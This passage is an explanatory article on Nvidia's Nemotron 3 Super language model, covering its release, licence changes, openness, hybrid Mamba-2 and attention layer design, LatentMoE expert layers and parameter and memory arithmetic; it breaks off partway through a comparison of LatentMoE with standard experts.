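# Nemotron 3 Super: design, capabilities and benchmark results

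## What Nemotron 3 Super is and what Nvidia released

Nemotron 3 Super is a large language model that Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips, released on 11 March 2026. It reads and writes text but can't process images or speech. According to the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), it has 120.6 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 12.7 billion of them for any one piece of text. The parameters, also called weights, are free to download. Nvidia built the model for agents. In these programs, a language model works towards a goal over many steps, calling tools such as a search engine or a code editor and reading the results before it decides on the next step.

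In the model card, Nvidia (2026) lists seven supported languages (English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Chinese) and gives automating IT support tickets as a typical use. By default, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but users can turn this off or choose a low-effort mode with shorter reasoning. The pretraining data, which give the model most of its general knowledge, end in June 2025, and the data for later training stages end in February 2026.

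Super is the middle of three sizes. Nvidia released the family's white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), together with Nano, the smallest model. The paper describes Super as intended for running groups of cooperating agents and high-volume work, and Ultra, the largest, as intended for the best accuracy. The table uses the rounded parameter counts in Nvidia's model names. Most of the dates come from Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the family, and Ultra's from its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

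| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15 December 2025 | 30 billion | 3 billion | text |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 11 March 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | text |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | April 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | text, images, audio, video |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 4 June 2026 | 550 billion | 55 billion | text |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11 August 2026 | 30 billion | 3 billion | text |
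| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 15 October 2026 | 120 billion | 12 billion | text, images, documents, video |

The direct successor took about seven months. Nvidia (2026) presented Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as a model of the same size that also handles pictures, documents and video, so that a company doesn't need to run a separate vision model. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, with a new architecture, for early 2027. The names can confuse anyone searching for these models, because Nvidia had already used "Nemotron-3" for an 8-billion-parameter model in 2023 and "Nemotron-4" for a 340-billion-parameter one in 2024, and an earlier Super was a 49-billion-parameter reworking of Meta's Llama.

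Nemotron 3 Super is part of a larger investment by Nvidia in open-weight models. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reported that the company plans to spend $26 billion on such models over five years, citing a filing with the US securities regulator.

### How the model reads and writes

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, and each has a number in a fixed list. For example, an agent might receive the instruction "The Oslo server is down, restart it". If, for simplicity, each word is one token and the input ends there, the last token is "it". Nemotron 3 Super looks up a row of 4,096 numbers for this token and passes the row through 88 layers in sequence. Each layer alters the row using its own parameters.

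In an attention layer, the row for "it" can draw directly on every earlier token. The layer computes three shorter rows for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of "it" with the keys of "The", "Oslo", "server" and the rest, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it mixes in. If "server" matches best, the row for "it" leaves the layer carrying information about the server. (Real attention layers seldom divide up their work so legibly, but the arithmetic is this.)

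The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when a new token arrives, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token, and an attention layer has to reread all of it each time the model writes another one, so long texts take more time and memory. For this reason, Nemotron 3 Super has only a few attention layers and relates tokens to each other mostly through Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size.

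The remaining layers process one token at a time. Each contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router that picks 22 of them for each token. The router may pick quite different experts for "it" and "Oslo". This design, called a mixture of experts, is why the model has two parameter counts. The computation for a single token involves 12.7 billion parameters, but memory must hold all 120.6 billion because the next token may need any of them. The design therefore reduces computation but doesn't let the model fit on a small machine. Nvidia's variant, LatentMoE, also compresses the row before it reaches the experts.

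After the last layer, the model converts the row for "it" into a probability for every token in its list. Software draws one of these tokens, perhaps "Restarting", adds it to the text, and repeats the process with that token.

A language model processes a prompt much faster than it generates a reply. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them in parallel, in a phase called prefill. When the model generates text, a phase called decoding, each token normally has to wait for the one before it, and the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory again at each step. A server can partly make up for this by generating text for many users at once. Agents need a lot of computation in both phases because they process long histories and generate long stretches of reasoning.

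### The two problems Nvidia set out to solve

*Introducing Nemotron 3 Super*, Nvidia's launch post for developers, describes two ways in which agents become expensive. The first is "context explosion". A model retains nothing between calls, so an agent has to resend the task, the tool outputs and its reasoning so far at every turn. Nvidia says this can take up to 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

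A hypothetical agent that works for 50 steps and adds 2,000 tokens at each step ends with a history of 100,000 tokens. If it resends the whole history at every step, it sends 2.55 million tokens in total. A server can skip most of the repeated computation by keeping the KV cache from the previous step, but it needs memory to store the cache. Nvidia also blames the growing history for goal drift, in which an agent gradually strays from its original task.

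The second problem is the "thinking tax". An agent has to reason at every step, even trivial ones, and a very large model that reasons at length each time is too slow and expensive for most uses.

Nvidia addresses agents' long histories with a context length of up to a million tokens, which lets an agent keep far more in view. In the general launch post, Nvidia also credits the long context with "preventing goal drift", but reports no test of this. A model may accept a text and still use it poorly, so the claim needs its own evidence.

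Nvidia proposes to reduce the thinking tax with a small number of active parameters, faster layers, and a division of labour between models. In software development, it suggests using Nano for simple changes, Super for changes that require a deeper understanding of the code, and proprietary models for expert-level coding. Nvidia's launch pitch for Super was therefore fairly modest. It presented the model as suited to the many tasks of medium difficulty in an agent's work, which is useful context for the benchmark tables.

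### What Nvidia released, and what it kept

The technical report lists five sets of weights. The download sizes below are those in Nvidia's software catalogue, on the page Nvidia's *Nemotron-3-Super-120B-A12B-BF16* (2026).

- The base model in BF16, a 16-bit number format. It has gone through pretraining only and is of use mainly to people who want to do the later training themselves.
- The post-trained model in BF16, at 230.27 GB. This is the finished model.
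- The same model in FP8, an 8-bit format, at 119.56 GB.
- The same model in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, at 74.85 GB.
- A reward model with 235 billion parameters, which judged the model's answers during the part of its training that aimed at human preferences.

Nemotron 3 Super is free to download, but the BF16 version won't run on a typical home computer. Nvidia's model card lists a minimum of eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. The NVFP4 version needs about a third of the space. The reward model is nearly twice the size of Super, and Nvidia derived it from Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

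Nvidia released training data and recipes along with the weights. It pretrained the model on 25 trillion tokens, drawn from a collection of 10 trillion distinct ones. In its general launch post, Nvidia promised more than 10 trillion tokens of training data in all, but in the model card it referred more cautiously to "major portions" of the pretraining collection. The two datasets new with Super are a group of synthetic texts on code, logic, economics and multiple-choice questions, and a collection of example conversations and practice tasks for agents. The recipes contain the code and settings for each stage from pretraining to evaluation.

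The release is incomplete for reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to make its better attempts more likely. Nvidia used 37 datasets for this stage and planned to release about ten of them, according to the same developer post that calls the model "fully open". Anyone who follows the recipe will therefore run a different reinforcement learning stage from the one that produced Nemotron 3 Super. In its December white paper, Nvidia had promised only the data it has the right to redistribute, which may explain the missing datasets. By August 2026 Nvidia counted 55 published reinforcement learning environments for the whole family, but that total doesn't show how many of Super's 37 datasets are now available.

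The data that Nvidia did publish also come with restrictions. According to its *LLM Info* page, access to the main pretraining collections requires manual approval, and users may use them only to train their own AI systems and may not redistribute them. Nvidia can end the arrangement on 30 days' notice, after which the user has 14 days to delete every copy. Most of the data for the later training stages have a much more permissive licence, Creative Commons Attribution, which allows reuse and redistribution as long as the user names the source.

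### Open weights, open source and the licence

Open weights means that anyone can download the parameters, run them and usually adapt them. Open source is a stricter term. It usually requires a licence that meets the definition of the Open Source Initiative, which approves software licences, and for an AI model many people also expect enough information about the data to build something equivalent. Nvidia's marketing has blurred the two. Nvidia calls the Nemotron models "truly open source" on its product page, but acknowledges on its reference page that the Open Source Initiative has approved none of their licences and that "open weights" is the accurate description.

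Even so, Super is much more open than most of its rivals. On launch day Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, gave it 83 out of 100 on its Openness Index (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026). Only models from Ai2, an American research institute, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, scored higher. (Nvidia's launch post claims the "top spot" for efficiency and openness, which holds only among models of similar size or accuracy.) Under Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology*, a model can earn up to three points on each of six counts: access to and licence for the weights, access to and licence for the data, and disclosure of and licence for the methods. The sum, out of 18, is scaled to 100, so 83 corresponds to 15 points. Super could not have earned full marks, because the index deducts points for data that a company shares only in part and for licences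 that require attribution.

The licence has changed since the launch. VentureBeat reported on launch day that Super came under the Nvidia Open Model License Agreement, and *Open-Source Speed Demon*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the same terms. Under that agreement, which Nvidia (2025) had last revised in October, users may run, sell and modify the model, and Nvidia claims no ownership of the model's output. Users lose their rights if they file a lawsuit alleging that the model infringes a patent or copyright, or if they disable or weaken a safety guardrail in the model without putting in "a substantially similar Guardrail" that suits the use. The guardrail clause could have applied to a developer who trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

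That licence no longer applies. The current model card lists the Nvidia Nemotron Open Model License instead, and a Reddit user, __JockY__, pointed to the switch in the change logs of the BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 files in *Nvidia updated the Nemotron Super 3 122B A12B license*. The post is undated, but Nvidia's reference page listed the new licence by August 2026, so the change happened between March and August. Nvidia (2025) dated the new licence 15 December, the day Nano came out, so the company could have used it for Super from the beginning.

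The newer text has no guardrail clause and makes the previously revocable grant of rights irrevocable. The lawsuit clause remains, and it now also covers claims that the model's output infringes a copyright or patent. Nvidia has since adopted a still more permissive licence, the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1, starting with Ultra, but as of August it had not applied that licence to Super.

The download pages for Super link to the licence on Nvidia's website instead of including its text. Nvidia itself points out that the text behind such a link can change without leaving a trace in the files' history, so companies that depend on these terms should keep a copy. Super was the most used Nemotron model on Nvidia's hosted service in August 2026, with 65 million calls in 30 days, but the model card carries a notice that support would end on 2 October. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep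 running them.

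## The layer stack: Mamba-2 and attention

Most language models are Transformers, which have one attention layer for every layer that processes each token separately. Nemotron 3 Super is a hybrid. Of its 88 layers, 40 are expert layers, 40 are Mamba-2 layers and only eight are attention layers. The layer diagram in the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, shows their order. In the table, M stands for a Mamba-2 layer, E for an expert layer and A for an attention layer.

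| Part of the stack | Pattern | Repeats | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | M E M E M E M A E | 3 | 27 |
| Second | M E M E M E M E M A E | 4 | 44 |
| Third | M E M E M E M A E | 1 | 9 |
| Last | M E M E M E M E | 1 | 8 |

The attention layers are numbers 8, 17, 26, 37, 48, 59, 70 and 79. Nvidia's check of the released weights, on the *Nemotron 3 Super* page for its Megatron Bridge training software, matches these layer counts. It lists 88 layers and 41 sets of router corrections, one for each expert layer and presumably one for the extra module that predicts several tokens at once.

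### The Mamba-2 recurrence

The fixed-size summary in a Mamba-2 layer, known as its state, is a grid of numbers, and every new token alters the whole grid. In slightly simplified notation, the update is:

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ

Here xₜ is the layer's input for token t, hₜ is the state after that token, and yₜ is the output. Aₜ is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old state. Bₜ controls where in the state the layer writes the input, and Cₜ controls what it reads out.

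The layer computes Bₜ, Cₜ and a gate, Δₜ, from the current token. The gate controls both how much the old state shrinks and how strongly the new token is written into it. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) explains that a high gate nearly resets the state in favour of the new token, while a low one mostly preserves the existing state. Ideally, the gate would be high for a server's name in a log and low for the filler around it.

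In Nemotron 3 Super, each Mamba-2 layer has 128 heads that run this recurrence in parallel. For each head, xₜ has 64 numbers and Bₜ has 128. Multiplying every number in xₜ by every number in Bₜ gives a grid of 8,192 numbers, so the 128 heads together hold 1,048,576.

Updating the grid takes as much work at token 10 as at token 900,000. The cost of a whole text therefore grows in proportion to its length. In an attention layer, token 900,000 needs 900,000 comparisons, and the total grows with the square of the length, as *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) also notes. (The Super report blames "the quadratic growth of the KV cache", but this is a slip. The computation grows quadratically, not the cache.)

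Software can rearrange these sequential-looking equations to process many tokens of a prompt at once, which avoids the slowness of handling long prompts one token at a time. Mamba-2 suits this much better than the original Mamba. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained 8-billion-parameter models of both kinds and found the original Mamba almost three times slower.

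### Why exact recall is hard

Suppose an agent needs the ticket number 48213, which it read about 10,000 tokens ago. The recurrence makes the layer's output a sum over all earlier tokens. Each token contributes its input, multiplied by how well its B matches the current C and by every shrinking factor applied since then. If those factors average 0.999, 37% of a contribution is left after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.005% after 10,000.

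A head can avoid this loss by keeping its factors very close to 1, but then it also retains thousands of other tokens in the same grid. Two entries can be read separately without interference only if their B vectors are perpendicular, and at most 128 vectors of 128 numbers can all be perpendicular to each other. With more entries than that, reading one also brings in parts of others. An attention layer doesn't have this problem because it caches a separate key and value for each token.

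Waleffe and colleagues measured the effect with a synthetic phone book. The model reads a list of names and numbers and must then give the number for one name. Their 8-billion-parameter Transformer was almost always right up to 4,096 tokens, its training length. The pure Mamba and Mamba-2 models started to fail at about 500 tokens, and more training didn't fix this in Mamba-2. The Mamba models' wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, as one would expect from a blurred record.

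The state's limited capacity explains only part of the problem. Even when Waleffe and colleagues gave the name before the phone book, so that the model had to keep only one entry, the pure Mamba models lagged behind the Transformer. Yarden and colleagues examined this case in two Mamba-2 models without attention layers. In one of them, putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books. They then left the entry unmarked but copied in the gate values from the marked version at the number's ten digits. This change alone brought accuracy almost up to the marked level, and raising the gates further at those digits made it nearly perfect.

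So the state could hold the number, but the layers often didn't write it strongly enough, which Yarden and colleagues traced to timing. Without the marker, a token's row took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the token was relevant, and the gates took several more layers to reflect it. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storing the number had already run, so a bigger state wouldn't fix the problem.

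### What the eight attention layers add

The attention layers give Nemotron 3 Super a second way to access earlier text. They use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same stored keys and values. Each layer has 32 query heads of dimension 128 but only two key heads and two value heads, so it can make 32 different comparisons per earlier token while storing a sixteenth as much data as 32 separate sets of keys and values would require.

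Waleffe and colleagues found that sharing keys and values in this way raised a hybrid's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by only about 0.04%. But their final 8-billion-parameter hybrid had eight key-value heads, so their results don't directly cover a design with two.

The attention layers have no positional embeddings. Attention alone doesn't account for word order, since a query matches a key equally well wherever the key is. Most Transformers correct this with RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. But a text longer than those in training produces angles the model wasn't trained on. Nvidia's white paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, says Mamba layers make RoPE unnecessary because they already supply information about position. Mamba layers process tokens in order, and in Super four of them run before the first attention layer.

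Waleffe and colleagues tested this choice on an 840-million-parameter hybrid. At the original length of 4,096 tokens, versions with and without RoPE scored about the same. After further training on texts of 16,384 tokens, the version without RoPE averaged 53.4 on five standard tests, against 52.6 for the better of two versions with it. The difference is small, but leaving RoPE out did no harm. An 8-billion-parameter hybrid without RoPE, trained on texts of up to 128,000 tokens, later handled phone books of more than 150,000 tokens perfectly.

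Two studies from September 2026 show how hybrids divide work between attention and recurrence. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, process a text, then deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items when they had only the KV cache, but got none right when they had only the recurrent state.

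Instructions about style showed the opposite pattern. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the KV cache could name French as the requested language but still replied in English. With only the recurrent state, it replied in French. Deleting half of a model's memory puts it in a condition that didn't occur in training, which could distort the result, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and the language came from the second.

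*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) is more relevant to Super because one of the models tested was Nemotron-H, an earlier Nvidia hybrid with four attention layers out of 52. The tests used two-step puzzles, such as locating a ball given that it belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. The recurrent layers carried the intermediate result, "Alice", up to an attention layer, which then looked up "garden". On one version of the task, attention layers accounted for 95% of this lookup.

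On a version with everyday words, the share fell to 86%, and some recurrent layers could do a lookup themselves. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent memory of several hybrids after the last attention layer, the odds of the matching answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The complete failure that Afendulev and colleagues saw therefore does not occur in all hybrids. But exact lookup in these models depends mainly on attention, and Super has eight attention layers.

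### The memory sum

For each token, an attention layer stores two keys and two values of 128 numbers each, or 512 numbers, so the eight attention layers store 4,096. In FP8, each number takes one byte, so the cache for a text of 1,048,576 tokens takes 4 GiB. If all 48 layers that relate tokens were attention layers of this kind, the cache would take 24 GiB. If those 48 layers also stored a separate key and value for each of the 32 query heads, it would take 384 GiB.

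The Mamba-2 layers add a fixed amount of memory. Forty layers with 1,048,576 numbers each hold about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB at 16 bits. That is as much as the KV cache of 20,480 tokens, and the server has to set it aside even for a one-line question. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super 120B A12B BF16*, a guide from vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives settings that keep the KV cache at 8 bits but the Mamba state at 32 to limit the build-up of rounding errors. This doubles the state to 168 MB, as much as the cache of 40,960 tokens.

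With these settings, a Mamba-2 layer needs more memory than the attention layer it replaces until the text reaches 8,192 tokens. This hardly matters for a single user, since even the smallest version of the weights takes 75 GB. But a server with many users needs a separate state for each conversation. For 100 conversations of 1,000 tokens, Super's cache and state take about 17 GB, compared with 2.5 GB for the hypothetical model with 48 attention layers. At 100,000 tokens per conversation, Super needs about 58 GB and the other model 246 GB. The design therefore benefits agents with long histories but does little for a service that handles short, unrelated questions.

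The fixed-size state also makes it harder for a server to reuse earlier computation. A server can cut a KV cache back to any earlier token and continue from there, for example when two conversations share the same opening. But it can't reliably recover an earlier Mamba state from a later one, so it needs a copy saved at the right point or has to process the text again.

### How rival designs differ

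Nvidia compares Super mainly with two open-weight models of similar size, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B. GPT-OSS has no recurrent layers. Half of its attention layers attend to the whole text, and the other half attend only to the last 128 tokens, so their cache stops growing at that length. Qwen3.5, like Super, combines recurrent and attention layers. The break-even lengths in the table are the text lengths beyond which Super's cache and state together take less memory than the other model's cache, assuming a 32-bit Mamba state.

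| Model | Layers that relate tokens | Numbers cached per further token | Break-even, 16-bit cache | Break-even, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 Mamba-2, 8 attention | 4,096 | | |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18 full attention, 18 short-range attention | 18,432 | about 5,800 tokens | about 11,800 tokens |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 36 Gated DeltaNet, 12 attention | 12,288 | about 10,400 tokens | about 20,900 tokens |

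The comparison with Qwen3.5 leaves out the fixed state of Qwen's 36 recurrent layers. Counting it would lower the break-even point at which Super starts to save memory. The comparison also omits the small cache of Super's module for predicting several tokens, which would have the opposite effect. All these figures concern memory only. Speed also depends on many other factors, including the software and the number format.

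Qwen3.5's recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, also have a fixed-size state. A Mamba-2 head can only fade its whole state and add to it, while Gated DeltaNet first looks up what the state already holds for the new token's key and subtracts some or all of it before writing. If a log records a server as down and later as up, Gated DeltaNet can replace the old entry and leave the others mostly unchanged. This should help with facts that change, although the state can still hold only a limited amount of information.

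Qwen3.5 also uses more attention. It has one attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers, as Afendulev and colleagues note, while Super has one for every five Mamba-2 layers. Attention therefore makes up 25% of the layers that relate tokens in Qwen3.5 and 17% in Super. Super's eight attention layers are 9% of its 88 layers, but that figure isn't comparable with Qwen's 25% because Nvidia counts the expert layers separately. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to combine the two types of layer. Attention provides accurate lookup, and the recurrent layers keep track of a changing situation.

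DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, keeps attention throughout its recent models but reduces the memory and computation it needs. It does this by compressing the stored keys and values and, in newer versions, by having each token attend to only some of the earlier ones. The cache still grows with the text, but more slowly than in an ordinary Transformer. Nvidia instead kept ordinary attention in a few layers and replaced the rest.

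### Controlled comparisons with Transformers

A better way to test whether the hybrid design reduces accuracy than comparing Super with its rivals is to train a hybrid and a Transformer on the same data. Super and its rivals also differ in data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the design's effect. Waleffe and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, ran the same-data test with 8-billion-parameter models and 3.5 trillion tokens. Their hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, four attention layers and 28 ordinary layers that process each token separately. It beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, averaging 55.8 against 53.2. On 23 further tasks with long texts, it matched or slightly exceeded the Transformer on average, but it had trouble with three that required combining several documents.

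Super's small share of attention layers comes from the same study. Waleffe and colleagues trained hybrids of 130 million parameters with different proportions of attention layers and found that prediction error was lowest when about 8% of the layers were attention. The result held at 840 million parameters. Nvidia used this proportion for Nemotron-H and a similar one for Super.

Nvidia's *Nemotron-H* (2025) repeated the comparison at the same size with 15 trillion tokens, and the hybrid's lead almost disappeared, averaging a quarter of a point. In the published scores, the hybrid was ahead on eight of 15 tasks (seven according to Nvidia's text), less than a point behind on three, and 1.3 to 2.9 points behind on the other four. Two of those four larger losses were in programming, but the hybrid won on close variants of both tests, so they probably mean little. The losses in mathematics are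 harder to dismiss, because the hybrid was behind on all three dedicated maths tests.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) provides more favourable evidence from outside Nvidia. This 7-billion-parameter model has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer and is otherwise closely comparable to Olmo 3, which uses attention throughout. It matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The result supports hybrids in general more than it supports Super's design, because Olmo Hybrid uses a different recurrent layer and a higher proportion of attention layers.

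None of these controlled comparisons involves a mixture of experts or a model close to 120 billion parameters. Nvidia's claim in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* that the hybrid design offers "better or on-par accuracy compared to standard Transformers" is based on its earlier models, and the company hasn't published a version of Super with attention throughout. The evidence makes a large loss of accuracy unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one, particularly on tasks that require combining exact details from many places in a long text.

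## Expert layers and the two parameter counts

The 40 expert layers, which process each token separately, hold about 95% of the model's parameters.

In an ordinary Transformer, this kind of layer is a single network made of two matrices. One expands the token's row of numbers and the other shrinks it back, with a nonlinear function in between. Every token passes through the whole network. In a mixture of experts, each expert is such a network, and the router is a further matrix that scores them for the current token. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

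y = Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here x is the token's row, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ is a weight based on that expert's score. The sum covers only the chosen experts. "Expert" is a loose term, since nobody assigns the networks a subject and any specialisation emerges in training. Nvidia's developer post suggests that separate experts might handle Python syntax and SQL logic, but it reports no measurement of this.

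### From 4,096 numbers to 1,024 and back

LatentMoE adds a compression step before the experts and an expansion step after them. In Nemotron 3 Super, a token such as "it" goes through an expert layer as follows.

1. The router multiplies the token's full row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 512 columns, one per expert. It converts each result into a score between 0 and 1 and picks 22 experts.
2. A second matrix compresses the same row to 1,024 numbers. All 512 experts share this matrix.
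3. Each chosen expert expands the 1,024 numbers to 2,688, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 1,024.
4. The layer adds up the 22 outputs, weighted by the router.
5. Another common matrix expands the sum to 4,096 numbers.
6. A shared expert, which processes every token, works on the original row at full width, with 5,376 numbers in its middle. The layer adds its output to the rest.

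In symbols, with W↓ for the compressing matrix, W↑ for the expanding one and S for the shared expert:

y = W↑ Σ pᵢ Eᵢ(W↓ x) + S(x)

The router works at full width, according to the technical report, *Nemotron 3 Super*, although Nvidia's developer post puts the compression "before routing decisions are made". *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a paper on Nvidia's training software, explains that this preserves the quality of the routing. Compressing 4,096 numbers to 1,024 generally loses some information, but the router can still use that information to choose experts because it reads the uncompressed row.

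### Why Nvidia compresses the token

Elango, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *LatentMoE*, based the design on five principles:

1. When a server handles few tokens at once, reading the experts' parameters from memory takes most of the time. An expert's size is proportional to its input width times the width of its middle.
2. When a busy server spreads the experts over many chips, sending tokens between the chips takes most of the time. This traffic is proportional to the input width times K, the number of experts chosen per token.
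3. Quality depends on K times the width of an expert's middle, so a designer should reduce neither.
4. Each task requires a minimum number of independent features. If the input width falls below this number, quality collapses.
5. Increasing both the number of experts and K improves quality, because the router has far more combinations to choose from.

The input width is the obvious thing to cut because it affects both memory traffic and communication between chips, but not the measure of quality. Elango and colleagues estimated both demands for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on 64 Nvidia GB200 chips. An expert would need to process at least 1,418 tokens at once before arithmetic, rather than memory, limited its speed. A service that aims for quick replies typically supplies a few hundred. On a busy server, communication would take about nine times as long as the experts' arithmetic. These calculations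 use the hardware's peak figures and assume that the experts are spread across many chips. A server that fits the whole model on one chip has no communication between chips to reduce.

Nvidia cut the experts' input width by a factor of 4, from 4,096 to 1,024, so that it could use more experts. A standard layer needing the same resources would have 128 experts and use 5.5 per token, while Super has 512 and uses 22. Both designs send 22,528 values to the experts for each token (4,096 × 5.5 or 1,024 × 22).

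Nvidia compared test models that use 6 of 128 experts with ones that use 22 of 512. Four times six would be 24, but the compressing and expanding matrices together have as many parameters as 1.5 compressed experts. That leaves 22.5, and a layer can't use half an expert, which is probably why Nvidia stopped at 22. The number of possible combinations rises from 5.4 billion to about 2 × 10³⁸, but a model trained on 25 trillion tokens can use only a tiny fraction of these, so the increase is a poor guide to how much quality improves.

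Each expert layer in Super runs 22 compressed experts, using slightly more compute than 5.5 full-width experts would. A compressed expert has a quarter of the parameters of a full-width one, so four of them need as much compute as one full-width expert. The compressing and expanding matrices add slightly more. The developer post's claim of "4x as many experts for the exact same computational cost as running one" is misleading because it leaves out the experts' smaller size and the compute these matrices use.

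### Keeping all the experts in use

Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts improve with the extra training and attract still more tokens, while the others learn little. An uneven load also wastes time, because chips with less work have to wait for the one holding the most popular experts.

Nvidia used two methods to balance the load across experts during training. First, each expert had a correction that the router added to its score when picking the 22 experts for a token. After each batch, the training software lowered the correction by 0.001 for overused experts and raised it by 0.001 for underused ones. Second, the training objective included a small penalty for uneven loads. Each batch had about 25 million tokens, so an even split would give each expert about 1.08 million tokens per layer.

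Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the report on a trillion-parameter model that also uses LatentMoE, compared these two kinds of remedy. They performed about equally well as long as the software counted each expert's load over the whole batch, across all chips. The counting method mattered much more than the choice of remedy. The Chinese company Moonshot replaced the gradual updates in its Kimi K3 model, which, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*, derives the allocation from the distribution of the router's scores.

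Microsoft AI's experiments also support the shared expert. Its own model alternates expert layers with ordinary ones and gained little or nothing from shared experts. But in a version where all of these layers had experts, which is closer to Super's design, replacing one of the eight chosen experts with a shared one improved training efficiency by about 10%. Super's shared expert has as many parameters as eight of its routed experts.

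### Where the parameters are

Each routed expert has two 1,024 × 2,688 matrices, which together hold 5.5 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 40 layers, the routed experts total 112.7 billion parameters. The technical report gives enough dimensions to calculate the other parameter counts. The table lists the counts in billions.

| Part | Total | Used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 112.743 | 4.844 |
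| Shared experts | 1.762 | 1.762 |
| Compressing and expanding matrices | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| Routers | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Mamba-2 layers | 4.385 | 4.385 |
| Attention layers | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Input embeddings | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Output matrix | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Sum | 120.669 | 12.770 |

The last two parts are the table that turns each token into a row of 4,096 numbers and the matrix that turns the final row into a probability for every token. Some models use one table for both purposes, but Super has two. Their size here assumes a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, a figure that isn't in the technical report but fits its totals.

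The sums are slightly higher than Nvidia's figures of 120.6 billion and 12.7 billion. Nvidia may not count the routers, since without them the sums are 120.585 billion and 12.686 billion, which round to its figures.

Nvidia also gives a figure of 12.1 billion active parameters "excluding embeddings". This must leave out only the input table, since removing the output matrix as well would give about 11.6 billion. It makes sense to count only the output matrix, because the model multiplies the final vector by the entire matrix, whereas it looks up one row of the input table without doing any arithmetic.

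The routed experts make up 93% of the total parameters but only 38% of the active ones. The other 7.9 billion active parameters are the same for every token, and more than half of them are in the Mamba-2 layers. Halving the number of experts chosen per token from 22 to 11 would therefore reduce the active count only from 12.7 billion to about 10.3 billion.

### What each count predicts

The memory needed for the weights depends on the total parameter count. At two bytes per parameter, 120.6 billion parameters take 241 GB. Nvidia's catalogue lists the BF16 version at only 230.27 GB, but if those are binary gigabytes (1,073,741,824 bytes each), the files hold about 123.6 billion parameters. The extra 3 billion are probably in the module that predicts several tokens at once. The released weights include a 41st set of router corrections, which suggests that this module contains an expert layer.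 Such a layer would account for 2.9 billion parameters.

The active count predicts the arithmetic per token, at least for short texts. Each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so 12.1 billion parameters require about 24 billion operations. Attention also compares each token with earlier ones, which adds work not included in any parameter count. In Super, this takes about 131,000 operations per earlier token. Beyond roughly 185,000 tokens of text, this attention work exceeds the arithmetic for the active parameters, and at a million tokens it is more than five times as large.

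The active count understates how much data a busy server has to read from memory. For a single user, the server reads 22 of the 512 routed experts in each expert layer per token, or 4%. But different users' tokens use different experts. If the choices were random, 16 users generating text at once would use about half of the experts at each step, and 64 users would use 94%. With 64 users, the server therefore reads nearly the whole model at each step, although 64 tokens share that read.

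A model's quality depends on its data, its training and how its parameters are arranged, as well as on the two parameter counts. Within a single design, more parameters usually help, even if the active count barely changes. Microsoft AI kept the number of chosen experts at eight and varied the total number. The version with 256 experts would have needed about 19% more training computation to match the one with 512, and about 35% more to match the one with 1,024.

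### LatentMoE against standard experts

Elango and colleagues compared LatentMoE with standard experts at nearly equal parameter counts, starting with models of 16 billion total and 2 billion active parameters. Compressing the input up to 4× preserved quality, measured by prediction error, when they added experts to match. With 4× compression and no additional experts, quality clearly fell.

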